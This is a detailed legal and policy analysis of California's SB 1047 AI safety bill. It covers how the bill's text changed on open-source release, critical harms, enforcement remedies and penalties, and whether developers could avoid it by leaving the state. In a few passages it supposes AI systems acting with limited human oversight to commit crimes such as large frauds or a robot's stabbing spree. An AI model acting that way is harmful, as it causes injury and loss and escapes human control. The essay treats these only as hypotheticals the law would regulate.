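Andrews reports in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* that Mozilla wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and EleutherAI, a research group that develops them. Without calling the bill a ban, the three organizations argued in their letter of 8 August, published by Mozilla, that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will write a ransom note with it, and that authorities should not expect open-source models to control their users either.

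The comparison holds in that neither developer can supervise what people do at home, but it is weaker on how much the tool contributes. A kidnapper without a word processor can use a pen, whereas the bill was about models that might let people do things they otherwise could not. The July text already excluded harm from information publicly available elsewhere, and the August amendments added a requirement that the developer's model had materially enabled the harm.

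The letter also warned that controlling users would damage their privacy. This objection applied more strongly to the spring version of the bill. Until 20 June, the bill required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that critical harms could be traced to the model "and any user responsible", which would have encouraged them to keep track of users. The privacy committee removed the reference to users. The bill still required developers to make the actions of models and derivatives traceable to those models. This is hard when strangers can alter the weights, but the requirement again applied only as far as reasonably possible.

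After the bill passed, Joel Burke, a policy analyst at Mozilla, told Andrews that it would be an undue burden for open-source developers to assure the state that nobody would use their products in particular ways. By then the bill required reasonable care and no longer used the word "assurance." Burke also complained that the bill did not account for the good open models do, including for safety. This complaint was better founded, because the bill's listed considerations for reasonable care covered protocols and risk management but not the benefits of a release.

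Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the July text contained "no specific benefits or protections for open-source models". This is true in the sense that no clause eased open-source developers' duties by name, because the committee had deleted the licence exception on 20 June. But the text limited the shutdown and incident-reporting duties for derivatives outside a developer's control, which mainly protected developers who published their weights. The firm also feared that an advisory committee on open source would issue guidelines that courts might treat as a standard of reasonable conduct. The 20 June text confined those guidelines to models that "lack the ability to cause or enable critical harms", so they would have had little bearing on the release of a dangerous model.

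Y Combinator listed responsibility for misuse among the burdens it called "unusual" in its separate letter to Wiener, quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento* (2024). The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, and should not pass "automatically" to a developer who could not have foreseen it. The bill did not make liability automatic, since the developer had to have broken a duty, and it did not excuse the user. But the Chamber was right that the bill made developers partly responsible for preventing other people's crimes, and anyone who rejects that principle had good reason to oppose every version.

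This argument implies that large companies would publish less. A letter to Wiener released in August by the House Science Committee Democrats in the US Congress points out that smaller firms have advanced models because bigger companies have made them available, and predicts that bigger companies would do this less if the original developer were held liable for misuse. A second letter, posted on the House Science Committee Democrats' site and addressed to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, describes the bill as "restricting the open-sourcing of sufficiently capable model derivatives". "Restricting" is more accurate than "banning". The letter adds that someone in another state could still publish such models and make them available in California, which is an argument about whether the restriction would work.

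Supporters replied that negligence law already required developers to take reasonable care. Brookings accepts that a jury might have found it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions, but argues that the bill would have made a difference to open source only where existing law did not already impose a similar standard. The supporters' reply is a good answer to the claim that responsibility for altered copies was wholly new. It is less convincing on the decision to publish, because a negligence claim normally follows an injury, while SB 1047 would have prohibited a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

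## What counted as a critical harm

SB 1047's safety duties required developers to test for and prevent only critical harms. In the enrolled text, these were catastrophes that a model had caused or "materially enabled". Critics who wrote that the bill covered phishing emails and search engines were wrong about that text. Their claim was more defensible between 20 June and the August amendments, when almost any contribution to a catastrophe might have counted.

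### The four kinds of harm

Until 20 June, the bill listed the harms in its definition of "hazardous capability", which meant a model's ability to be used to enable one of them. "Critical harm" meant a harm on that list. The privacy committee dropped "hazardous capability" and moved the list into the definition of "critical harm". The bill kept the same four categories of harm throughout, though their limits changed.

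| Harm | 5 June | 20 June | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties | Same | Same |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | At least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, in one incident or several related ones | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, from attacks that a model conducts or gives precise instructions for |
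| Autonomous conduct | At least $500 million of damage from conduct that would break the Penal Code and that injures someone or takes or harms property | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from conduct that would be a serious or violent felony | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from conduct with limited human oversight that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence |
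| Other | Grave threats to public safety and security of comparable severity | Grave harms of comparable severity | Same as 20 June |

The $500 million threshold never applied to weapons. Under its own category, a weapon counted only if it caused mass casualties, a phrase the bill did not define. A radiological device that made a city centre uninhabitable without killing many people would have had to qualify under the last category. Under their own category, cyberattacks counted only if they caused enough financial damage, until the committee added mass casualties as an alternative on 20 June. Before then, an attack on hospitals that killed hundreds of patients but caused $50 million in damage would also have had to qualify under the last category.

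"Critical infrastructure" meant systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) gave examples such as attacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He was answering Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in the US Congress, who had complained that the bill neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She described the bill's scope largely accurately, and Wiener replied that other bills dealt with those problems.

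The category for autonomous conduct changed most. Before 5 June it covered any conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. The 5 June text in the California Legislature's record added that the human in this comparison must have the necessary mental state, and that the conduct must injure someone or take or harm property. The "serious or violent felony" wording of 20 June was narrower still. California's lists of such felonies consist mainly of crimes like murder, robbery and arson, so they might not have covered an AI system's theft of $1 billion by fraud. The enrolled text would have covered that theft. But this category would not have applied if a system running part of the grid caused a $600 million blackout through a mistake that would be only carelessness in a human engineer.

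Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill was unnecessary because federal law already made it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, while SB 1047 required precautions from the company whose model an attacker might use. They are also of little help when a model acts on its own and no human intended the crime.

### How closely the model had to be involved

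According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the 20 March version, a capability was hazardous only if it could enable a harm "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. Under the 5 June text, an attacker's alternatives also included covered models that qualified for the limited duty exemption, so a more powerful model's help did not count if an exempt model would have served the attacker nearly as well.

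The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this wording excluded too much. They wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the model's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife". One robot would probably not have caused $500 million of damage anyway, but the wording was still flawed. Asking what someone could have done without the model makes sense when the model supplies information to an attacker, but not much sense when the model itself does the killing, since there may be no attacker who would otherwise have used a knife.

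Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harms that came from "otherwise publicly accessible" information. Its staff called this imperfect because it would in effect give advanced AI some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. They also said it ignored the possibility that the information online had come from another advanced AI.

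A third problem, which the staff did not mention, was that without the comparison, the definition covered harms "caused or enabled by" a model but set no minimum for how much the model had to help. The narrow exclusion applied only to information, so a model that gave an attacker minor practical help could arguably have "enabled" the harm.

In August the legislature changed "enabled" to "materially enabled". The enrolled text from the California Legislature also excluded three kinds of harm:

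- harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public sources other than a covered model or its derivatives;
- harm from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to cause or enable the harm;
- harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

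The words "other than a covered model" at least partly addressed the committee's concern about AI-written information. The reference to an ordinary person narrowed the exclusion. Calvin explains that a model that helped someone make a bioweapon by combining information from obscure virology papers would still fall within the definition, even though every paper was public. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* places "easily googleable" bioweapon recipes outside it.

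This still left the question of models that can do what many human specialists already do. A proposal on the LessWrong page of thezvi's guide to the bill would have excluded any information a human expert could obtain, perhaps only for cyberattacks. The argument was that models should be allowed to write computer viruses because people already can. The enrolled text did not go that far. Its approach is easier to defend for biology than for routine programming, because few people have expertise in biology and a model could give it to many more.

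### The phishing email

The best-known example of ordinary misuse comes from an article in *The Orange County Register* by Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which Chamber of Progress quotes on its page against the bill. Ball imagined a skilled coder with poor English who wants to break into a city's wastewater treatment plant. The coder asks a model such as ChatGPT to write a professional email posing as the plant's IT director, then uses the email to steal passwords. He writes all the malicious code himself. Ball wrote that the model's developer might face an investigation for perjury, and compared this with prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

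Suppose the model is large enough for the bill to cover it. Under the enrolled definition, the case would go as follows.

1. The plant probably counts as critical infrastructure, because losing a large city's wastewater treatment would seriously affect public health.
2. Stolen passwords are not a critical harm. The attacker would have to use them to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and few attacks on a single plant would come close.
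3. If he succeeded, the state would have to show that the model had conducted the cyberattack or given precise instructions for it. The model wrote one message, which the attacker sent himself, and it told him nothing about how to attack the plant.
4. The model must also have materially enabled the harm. This is the most arguable step, because his own English might have given him away. But he could have hired a translator or used a smaller model. The sponsors' summary says judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, and here he probably could.
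5. The exclusions add little. The email was new text rather than public information, so the first exclusion does not clearly apply. The second is a poor fit because he used his code alongside the model and did not combine the two. The third largely repeats the test in step 4.

In nearly every realistic case, the damage in the example is therefore too small to count as a critical harm, and even if the attack is catastrophic, the model's role in it does not meet the definition. The example also does not qualify under the 5 June text, which the Chamber quotes elsewhere on the same page, because a competent email in English was not "significantly more difficult" to get without a covered model.

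The example works best against the 20 June text. The amendment that fixed the stabbing-robot problem had accidentally strengthened the critics' case about phishing. The text no longer included the comparison, did not yet require precise instructions, and set no minimum for what counted as "enabled". If the attack had killed thousands of people, a lawyer could have argued that the email helped to enable it.

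Ball also asked how a developer could know the purpose of such an innocent-looking email, but the bill did not require developers to work out each user's intentions. The Chamber itself described the bill as requiring developers to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome" of anyone using their tool, which leaves out the bill's limit to catastrophes.

The comparison with Ford has a similar weakness, because a bank robbery is not a catastrophe. A Mustang is also replaceable, like the word processor in Mozilla's comparison, since a robber who cannot get one can take another car. The definition in the enrolled bill excluded that kind of help. Perjury also did not depend on what a customer did with the product.

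### Search engines and "pedestrian software"

Y Combinator's claim was about which software the bill would cover rather than about misuse. Wiener quotes Y Combinator as warning in its letter that a "frontier model" designation could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm or any social media recommendation algorithm, and that courts could easily apply the bill to "even pedestrian software". Silicon Republic reported on the letter on 24 June, four days after the state published the privacy committee's amendments.

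Wiener replied that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model". That was not quite right, since the bill's text at the time created a Frontier Model Division, but the term did not affect which software the bill covered. His main and better answer was that a model also had to pass the compute and cost thresholds, which no existing search or recommendation algorithm was known to come near.

The bill's definition of artificial intelligence would not have excluded these products. It covered systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments". A search engine plausibly does this when it ranks pages. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis includes a similar definition from California's privacy agency, which lists recommendations as one kind of output. Andreessen Horowitz complained that "outputs", "influence" and "environments"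 were undefined and might bring in "a wide array of ordinary tools". The firm was right that this definition was broad, but the bill imposed no duties for a tool that met only this definition.

A future recommendation algorithm might have passed the thresholds. Because the limited duty exemption was removed on 20 June, its developer would then have had to test it for critical harms that it almost certainly could not cause. This wasted effort is the valid part of Y Combinator's objection. But the duties would not have regulated how the algorithm ranked posts.

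The hardest case is a recommendation algorithm that spreads calls for violence before a massacre. The algorithm acts with limited human supervision and people die, but the autonomous-conduct category also requires that a human who did the same thing would be guilty of a qualifying crime, or of soliciting or aiding one. Someone who promotes popular posts without meaning to encourage violence would normally not be guilty of soliciting or aiding a crime.

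### Open-ended wording

The last category, "other grave harms", gave critics a better argument than phishing did. The bill did not list every harm a developer had to consider, so a developer could not make a complete list either. The category had a reasonable purpose, since drafters could hardly foresee every catastrophe. For example, an engineered disease that destroyed the state's crops might kill nobody and involve no cyberattack.

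The category covered only harms that were grave, concerned public safety and security, and were comparable to the listed harms. Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, so they probably would have refused to apply this one to cases that the specific categories left out, such as the phishing email or the blackout caused by carelessness. That still left a company uncertain when deciding whether to release a model. The committee's change from "threats" to "harms" helped a little, because a threat can be grave even if nothing happens.

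The 5 June and 20 June texts counted cyberattack damage over "multiple related incidents" without explaining what made incidents related. If criminals used the same model in 5,000 attacks on hospitals and each cost $100,000, the total would reach $500 million. If a court had decided that using the same model made the attacks related, ordinary cybercrimes could together have counted as a critical harm. The enrolled text still allowed damage from a "series of cyberattacks" to be added up, but the model had to conduct the attacks or provide precise instructions for them.

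The bill also left "damage" undefined, so it is unclear, for example, whether a fall in a bank's share price after an attack would have counted towards the $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53, the 2025 bill, describes a clause that excludes lost equity value from damage to or loss of property. SB 53's list of harms, as shown in the same analysis, does not end with a category for other comparable harms.

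The word "materially" clarified less than its supporters suggested. The enrolled text did not define it. The sponsors' test was whether the attacker could have managed without the model, which would have been hard to apply where a model saved an expert several months of work. The drafters also left the older phrase "causing or enabling a critical harm" in the clause on testing. This slip probably made no difference, because a harm counted as critical only if a model had caused or materially enabled it.

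### The governor's "most basic functions"

Newsom (2024) objected in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill did not account for whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that it instead applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

He was right about what triggered the duties. The definition of a covered model did not depend on its use, so a company that trained one only to summarise emails would have needed the same protocol, shutdown capability and annual audit as one that trained a model for biological research. The bill did mention one high-risk setting, critical infrastructure, by requiring developers to consider whether shutting down a model could disrupt it, but this did not change which models the bill covered.

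The passage is misleading about what the standards governed. The bill set no standard for summarising emails, and a bad summary was not a critical harm. The developer had to find out whether the model could also help someone build a weapon or attack the grid. The developer could not have learned this from the model's intended use, because a general model can do many things it was not trained for, and anyone who stole the weights could use it for any of them.

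thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, answered that the bill "does not restrict 'basic functions'". That is correct, but Newsom had written that the bill applied standards to them, not that it restricted them. His wording fits a complaint about cost, since a company with a harmless large model would have had to pay for tests and audits. It does not support the impression that the state would have supervised everyday uses of AI.

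## When the state could sue, and for how much

The California Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047 by suing developers in civil court. Under the June and July texts, the state could seek a fine before a model had hurt anyone, but it could rarely get an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). The August amendments reversed this. Brookings described the result incorrectly in an article that also corrected other people's errors.

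The 3 July version in the California Legislature's record also let the state's Labor Commissioner sue over retaliation against whistleblowers. No version from June onwards let victims of a catastrophe sue under the bill itself, though every one preserved victims' rights under existing law.

### The Frontier Model Division's "police powers"

The unnamed critic quoted by Brookings said that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and complained that it would throw developers in jail. The claim was therefore about law enforcement. American lawyers use "police power" more broadly, for a state's general authority to protect health and safety, which any safety law exercises.

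The July text gave the Division these main functions:

- reviewing developers' annual certifications and publishing a summary;
- advising the Attorney General on possible violations;
- issuing guidance on safety and audits;
- publishing anonymised reports of safety incidents;
- issuing guidance on which AI events might amount to a state of emergency, and appointing a committee to advise the governor on declaring one;
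- charging fees to cover its costs;
- proposing jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could reject;
- revising the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027.

The Division would have had no police powers, and could not have searched offices, questioned witnesses, imposed fines or filed lawsuits. Its closest thing to an investigative power would have been the right to see the records that operators of large computing clusters kept about certain customers. In an emergency, only the governor could have given orders.

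The Division did have real influence as a regulator, especially before 20 June. The 5 June text, as published by the California Legislature, required a developer without the limited duty exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's own. A developer that ignored that guidance would have broken the law, and the Attorney General could have sued. The 20 June amendments only required developers to "consider" the guidance, but they also put the Division in charge of accrediting the auditors whose approval developers would need from 2028. Privacy committee staff wrote in the California Legislature's analysis that this power and the power over thresholds would let the Division "determine how strictly to enforce compliance". The July text removed the accreditation power.

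A critic could fairly have objected that the Division would both advise the state on whom to sue and propose how juries should judge those cases. In August the legislature removed the Division from the bill and assigned its work on thresholds, guidance and audits to the existing Government Operations Agency. The enrolled text did not give that agency the job of advising the Attorney General.

### Remedies in each version

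| Remedy | 5 June and 20 June | 3 July | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on a developer | No harm needed | No harm needed | Only if the violation caused harm or was an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction | Only after harm or with an imminent threat | Same | No such condition |
| Deletion of the model | Same condition as an injunction | Same condition as an injunction | Not mentioned |
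| Full shutdown | No harm needed for violations from 2026; imminent threat needed before then | Same condition as an injunction | Not mentioned |
| Damages, including punitive damages | No stated condition | No stated condition | No stated condition |

"Harm" in the table means death or bodily harm, harm to property, or theft. No version of the penalty applied to violations before 2026.

Under the June and July texts, the state could seek millions of dollars from a developer that trained a covered model without writing a safety protocol. But it could not get an injunction making the developer write one unless the model had already hurt someone or posed an imminent threat. A court might have ordered it under its general power to grant "other relief," but a judge would probably have hesitated to use that power to avoid an express limit.

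The committee's June analysis wrongly states that damages and shutdown orders were also available only after harm or with an imminent threat. The clause containing that condition covered only "this paragraph", which dealt with injunctions and deletion. The mistake mattered little in practice for damages, which normally require a loss to compensate. It mattered more for shutdown, because from 2026 a court could have ordered a model offline without finding any harm.

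Under the enrolled text in the California Legislature's record, the developer without a protocol would have faced no penalty if its failure had caused no harm and posed no imminent risk, but the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it to comply. The text no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion. A court could still have ordered a developer to stop offering a model, since that is an ordinary use of an injunction.

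Calvin writes that existing California law allows injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, which makes the bar "high but reachable". The bar may have been lower for the Attorney General, because SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a government body sues under such a law and shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

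### What a violation could cost

From 5 June, the maximum penalty for a first violation was 10 per cent of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and the maximum for any later violation was 30 per cent. If a company had trained a model using $150 million of computing, which buys about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour, a court could have ordered it to pay up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for each later one.

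Before 5 June, the percentages applied to the full cost of developing the model, excluding labour. If the same company had also spent $50 million on data and $40 million on experiments, the base would have been $240 million and the maximum penalties $24 million and $72 million. The change lowered the penalties. It also made them easier to calculate, because the court no longer had to decide which expenses belonged to which model.

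The bill did not explain how to count violations. A company that had no protocol, no shutdown capability and no record of its tests might have committed one violation or three. If there were three, and the second and third counted as "subsequent", the maximum penalty for the $150 million model would have been $105 million. The enrolled text capped total penalties for related violations at $10 million for auditors and operators of computing clusters, but set no such cap for developers.

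The base for the penalty was also unclear when a covered model was made by fine-tuning. A developer whose fine-tuning just met the threshold, with about $42 million of computing, could have owed up to $4.2 million for a first violation. The penalty could have been several times larger if the computing "used to train the covered model" included the original training, which another company had paid for.

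The July text applied the same percentages to every violation, including retaliation against a whistleblower. A company that punished an employee for reporting a problem with the $150 million model could have owed $15 million. In August the legislature tied that penalty to the Labor Code, which caps it at $10,000 per violation. The new caps on penalties for cluster operators were $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, regardless of harm.

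Andreessen Horowitz called the penalties "massive". A $15 million fine would have been serious for a startup that had spent most of its money on one model. But after a catastrophe it would have been small compared with the damages, since it equals 3 per cent of the $500 million of damage that could make a cyberattack a critical harm. The firm also wrote as if the Attorney General could "impose" penalties and order shutdowns, but the Attorney General could only ask a court for either. Under the July text, which the firm was discussing, the court could order a shutdown only after harm or with an imminent threat, a condition the firm's letter left out.

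### The error in the Brookings account

Brookings wrote that after the final amendments the Attorney General could sue "only" once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, and could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before any harm. Brookings called this the most significant amendment, attributed it to a request from Anthropic, and concluded that it greatly reduced the protection the bill offered. Wiener made a similar overstatement when defending the bill.

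Section 22606 of the enrolled text began by authorising the Attorney General to sue "for a violation of this chapter", with no mention of harm. Of the remedies it then listed, only the 10 and 30 per cent penalty required harm or imminent risk. "Injunctive or declaratory relief" was listed separately, without that condition. (Declaratory relief is a court's ruling on what the law requires.) The Attorney General could therefore have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm, though not for a fine. Brookings had the change on injunctions backwards, because the earlier texts had required harm or an imminent threat and the enrolled text did not.

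Brookings also overstated how much harm the penalty required. A violation that injured one person or caused a theft would have been enough, even without a critical harm. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity duties and somebody stole the model's weights, the state could have argued that the violation had caused a "theft or misappropriation of property", even if the thief never used the weights.

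Calvin described the amendment correctly in August, writing that developers could face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings was right that the change weakened the bill in one respect, because a company that expects no fine has less reason to obey before a court orders it to. How much it weakened the bill depends on how often the Attorney General would have discovered violations early enough to seek an order. The annual audits, published protocols and 72-hour incident reports would have helped the Attorney General discover them.

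### How much of the liability was new

According to Andreessen Horowitz, Wiener argued in his July letter that the bill created no new liability for startups, partly because existing law already made developers liable. Brookings also held that negligence law already covered AI development, and concluded that the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for the largest models.

The premise is correct but incomplete. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and it has no exception for AI. In 2024, however, it was uncertain how courts would apply that rule to an AI developer whose model was misused by a criminal. California courts do not always hold one party responsible for failing to prevent another's crime. They consider, among other things, how foreseeable the harm was and how closely it was connected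 to the defendant's conduct. SB 1047 would have imposed the duty by statute, so its clarification would have prevented developers from arguing that they had no such duty, an argument they might otherwise have won.

Some opponents of the bill also saw negligence law as a suitable basis for AI policy. Dean Ball, who devised the phishing example, later drafted a federal bill to replace precautionary state rules with a three-year "learning period". One aim of the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a means of holding AI developers accountable. Common law is made by judges and includes most of negligence law. The aim implies that existing law reaches AI developers, as Wiener assumed, but needs clarifying.

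Andreessen Horowitz replied to Wiener that existing liability was limited because contracts govern most software use. It cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), in which a homeowner accused his bank of carelessly handling his requests to change his loan terms. The California Supreme Court rejected his negligence claim under the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence suits over purely financial losses that arise from a contract.

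The case gives the firm's argument little support. SB 1047 was mainly about deaths, injuries and damage to property, which the economic loss rule does not cover. The victims of a biological attack would also have had no contract with the company whose model the attacker used.

The firm would have had a stronger precedent in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), in which local businesses lost income after a gas storage leak drove residents away. The same court held that the businesses could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, even though they had no contract with the gas company. A cyberattack that closed the banking system for a week might likewise cost third parties $500 million without causing physical damage. They probably could not have recovered that money in negligence, but SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages" for a violation and did not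 exclude financial losses.

The firm's claim about "extraordinary remedies" is partly right. Negligence law already allowed damages, including punitive damages if the defendant had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. But it has no penalty based on the cost of training a model, and it normally allows a claim only after somebody has suffered a loss. Under the July text, the state could have fined a developer whose carelessness had harmed nobody. That liability was new, and the August amendment removed much of it.

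The duties to publish a protocol, hire auditors and report incidents were also new. Andreessen Horowitz made the fair complaint that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety to use. It also warned that competitors could get confidential reports through "a simple California Public Records Act request". The July text had no protection against this, although the Public Records Act already let agencies withhold some trade secrets. The enrolled text exempted protocols and auditors' reports from the Public Records Act, but not statements of compliance or incident reports.

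Two clauses that the firm did not cite in this part of its letter support its case better than *Sheen* does. One, which dates from July, banned contract terms that waived or shifted liability, so a developer could not have used its terms of service to escape liability. The other, in the bill from at least June, directed courts to disregard a company's legal structure if affiliated companies had arranged it to avoid liability unreasonably and the arrangement would stop the state from collecting.

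The bill could also have made private lawsuits easier to win. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed and to protect people like the victim. Someone injured in an attack could have shown that a developer hadn't run a required safety test, and the developer would then have had to justify not running it. The victim would still have had to prove that the violation caused the injury.

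## The claim that AI companies would leave California

Opponents of SB 1047 claimed that a developer could escape the bill by moving out of California, and predicted that many would. The legal claim was mostly wrong, because a company that moved its headquarters but kept offering its models to Californians would very probably still have had duties under the bill. Wiener usually answered that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, but it contained no such clause. The veto prevented any direct test of the prediction, and opponents offered only weak evidence for it.

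### What opponents predicted

Y Combinator wrote in its June letter that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens, and that this created "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Andreessen Horowitz warned of "another government decision that pushes tech companies out of California" and said that developers might move to other states or abroad. Chamber of Progress wrote that the bill encouraged technology companies "to flee the state" with their tax revenue, and called the perjury clause a "surefire way" to force developers out.

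On 21 August OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The company did not say it would leave. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, the California congresswoman, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

Few opponents estimated how many companies would leave. Publicnow's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* reports the boldest forecast, from the consultancy Encina Advisors, which expected "substantial portions" of the state's AI-related industries to close or move away. Encina's reason was that both startups and established companies would be uncertain about their liability, though most startups would have had no duties under the bill. The National Venture Capital Association was more careful, writing that "even a slight migration" of AI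 startups could hurt the state budget, which depends heavily on capital gains taxes (NVCA, 2024). That concern about the budget is reasonable, but it does not show that any startup would move.

### Whether a company could escape by moving

Wiener answered the legal claim in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He wrote that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever it was headquartered, "the same way that California's data privacy laws work". A laboratory could therefore avoid the bill only by ceasing to do business in California. He repeated the argument in his reply to OpenAI, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reports. Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, stated the same point as fact.

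Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that the bill contained no such rule, and that nothing in it required a developer to do business in California, deal with Californians or "interact with the state in any way". The firm concluded that the bill would not regulate developers outside California, so companies could avoid its burdens by leaving the state.

The firm was right about the bill's text. The enrolled version from the California Legislature defined a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model, and did not mention where the person was or who the customers were. It did limit "critical infrastructure" to systems whose loss would be debilitating "in the state", but this narrowed one kind of harm, not who had duties under the bill. *Regulating the Future* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, also found no requirement that anyone develop, train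 or offer the model in California.

The California Consumer Privacy Act, which Wiener used as his comparison, has the clause that SB 1047 lacks. It covers a company only if the company "does business in the State of California" and meets certain other tests. The legislature could easily have copied those words, but it did not add such a clause when it rewrote much of SB 1047 in the three weeks after Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the gap.

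Read literally, a definition with no geographical limit covers everyone who trains a covered model anywhere in the world, so a developer could not avoid the bill by moving to Texas. The firm reached the opposite conclusion by relying on California courts' presumption that the legislature does not mean to regulate events outside the state unless a law's language, purpose or history indicates that it does.

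The main modern case is *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), in which employees who lived in other states sued a California company over unpaid overtime. Littler, an employment law firm, explains that the California Supreme Court found nothing in the text or history of the state's unfair competition law that extended it to work done outside California. Oracle had decided at its California headquarters not to pay the overtime, but Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that this made no difference because the unlawful act was the failure to pay, not the decision. The court did apply California's overtime rules to days the employees had worked in the state.

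*Sullivan* suggests that a court would have given much more weight to where the regulated conduct took place than to where the company had its headquarters. Some of SB 1047's duties concerned making a model available to the public. Offering a model to Californians is conduct in California even if the company is based in Austin, so those duties would very likely have applied to any developer with Californian users.

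It is harder to assign a location to the duties that came before training. OpenAI is a San Francisco company, but it trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's machines in Iowa. If training happens where the chips are, the presumption might have exempted some San Francisco laboratories from those duties without their moving. A court would more likely have looked at where the staff worked, since the violation would have been their failure to write a protocol or protect the model. The bill's purpose also supported a broad reading, because a model trained in Texas can help someone attack California's electric grid, and the bill required courts to construe its text liberally.

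The table compares the two readings for a company that trains a covered model.

| What the company does | Literal reading | With the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters to Texas; keeps its staff and users in California | Covered | Covered |
| Moves its headquarters and staff; still offers the model in California | Covered | Release duties very likely apply; training duties uncertain |
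| Stays in California; withholds the model from Californians | Covered | Training duties apply; release duties uncertain |
| Moves everything and withholds the model from Californians | Covered on paper, but open to constitutional challenge | Probably not covered |

Wiener was therefore wrong about the bill's wording but mostly right about its effect. His reading is stronger for a company that wanted to keep its Californian customers, the case both sides had in mind. Y Combinator's statement that companies outside California would be free of the burden was false for any developer that trained a covered model and had Californian customers. Lofgren's worry about incorporation was also misplaced, since nothing in the bill depended on where a company was incorporated, and most large technology companies are already Delaware corporations.

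### Interstate commerce

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unconstitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has not acted. States may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they also may not place burdens on interstate commerce that are clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. The firm called SB 1047's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil".

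The Supreme Court had considered a similar challenge a year earlier in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, and most of the farmers affected were in other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. They argued for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that in practice control commerce in other states. NYU's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to California Law Alleged to Burden Out-of-State Industry* (2023) explains that all nine justices rejected that rule.

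The producers also lost under *Pike*, although no single opinion on that question won a majority. Andreessen Horowitz was right that most of the justices wanted to keep the balancing test, but the decision still made such cases hard to win. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) note in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an article for Andreessen Horowitz, that the Court stressed that farmers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. The Court did not accept that compliance costs alone were enough to strike down the law, at least where producers could pass some of them on to customers.

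SB 1047 did not favour Californian companies, and its costs would have fallen on a few very large developers. Its benefits were uncertain, but a court was very unlikely to find that preventing mass casualties had no value to Californians. A challenger's best argument was that AI developers had fewer choices than pig farmers. A company trains a model once and cannot cheaply train a separate version for California. On the literal reading of the bill, it also could not avoid the rules by leaving the Californian market. *Ross* offers challengers little help on the difficulty of training a separate version. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* cites an earlier case, about petrol stations in Maryland, in which the Court refused to protect an industry's preferred "methods of operation".

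A judge could have read SB 1047 as covering only developers with some connection to California. The bill also had a severability clause, so if a court had ruled that it could not apply to a company with no such connection, the rest would have stayed in force.

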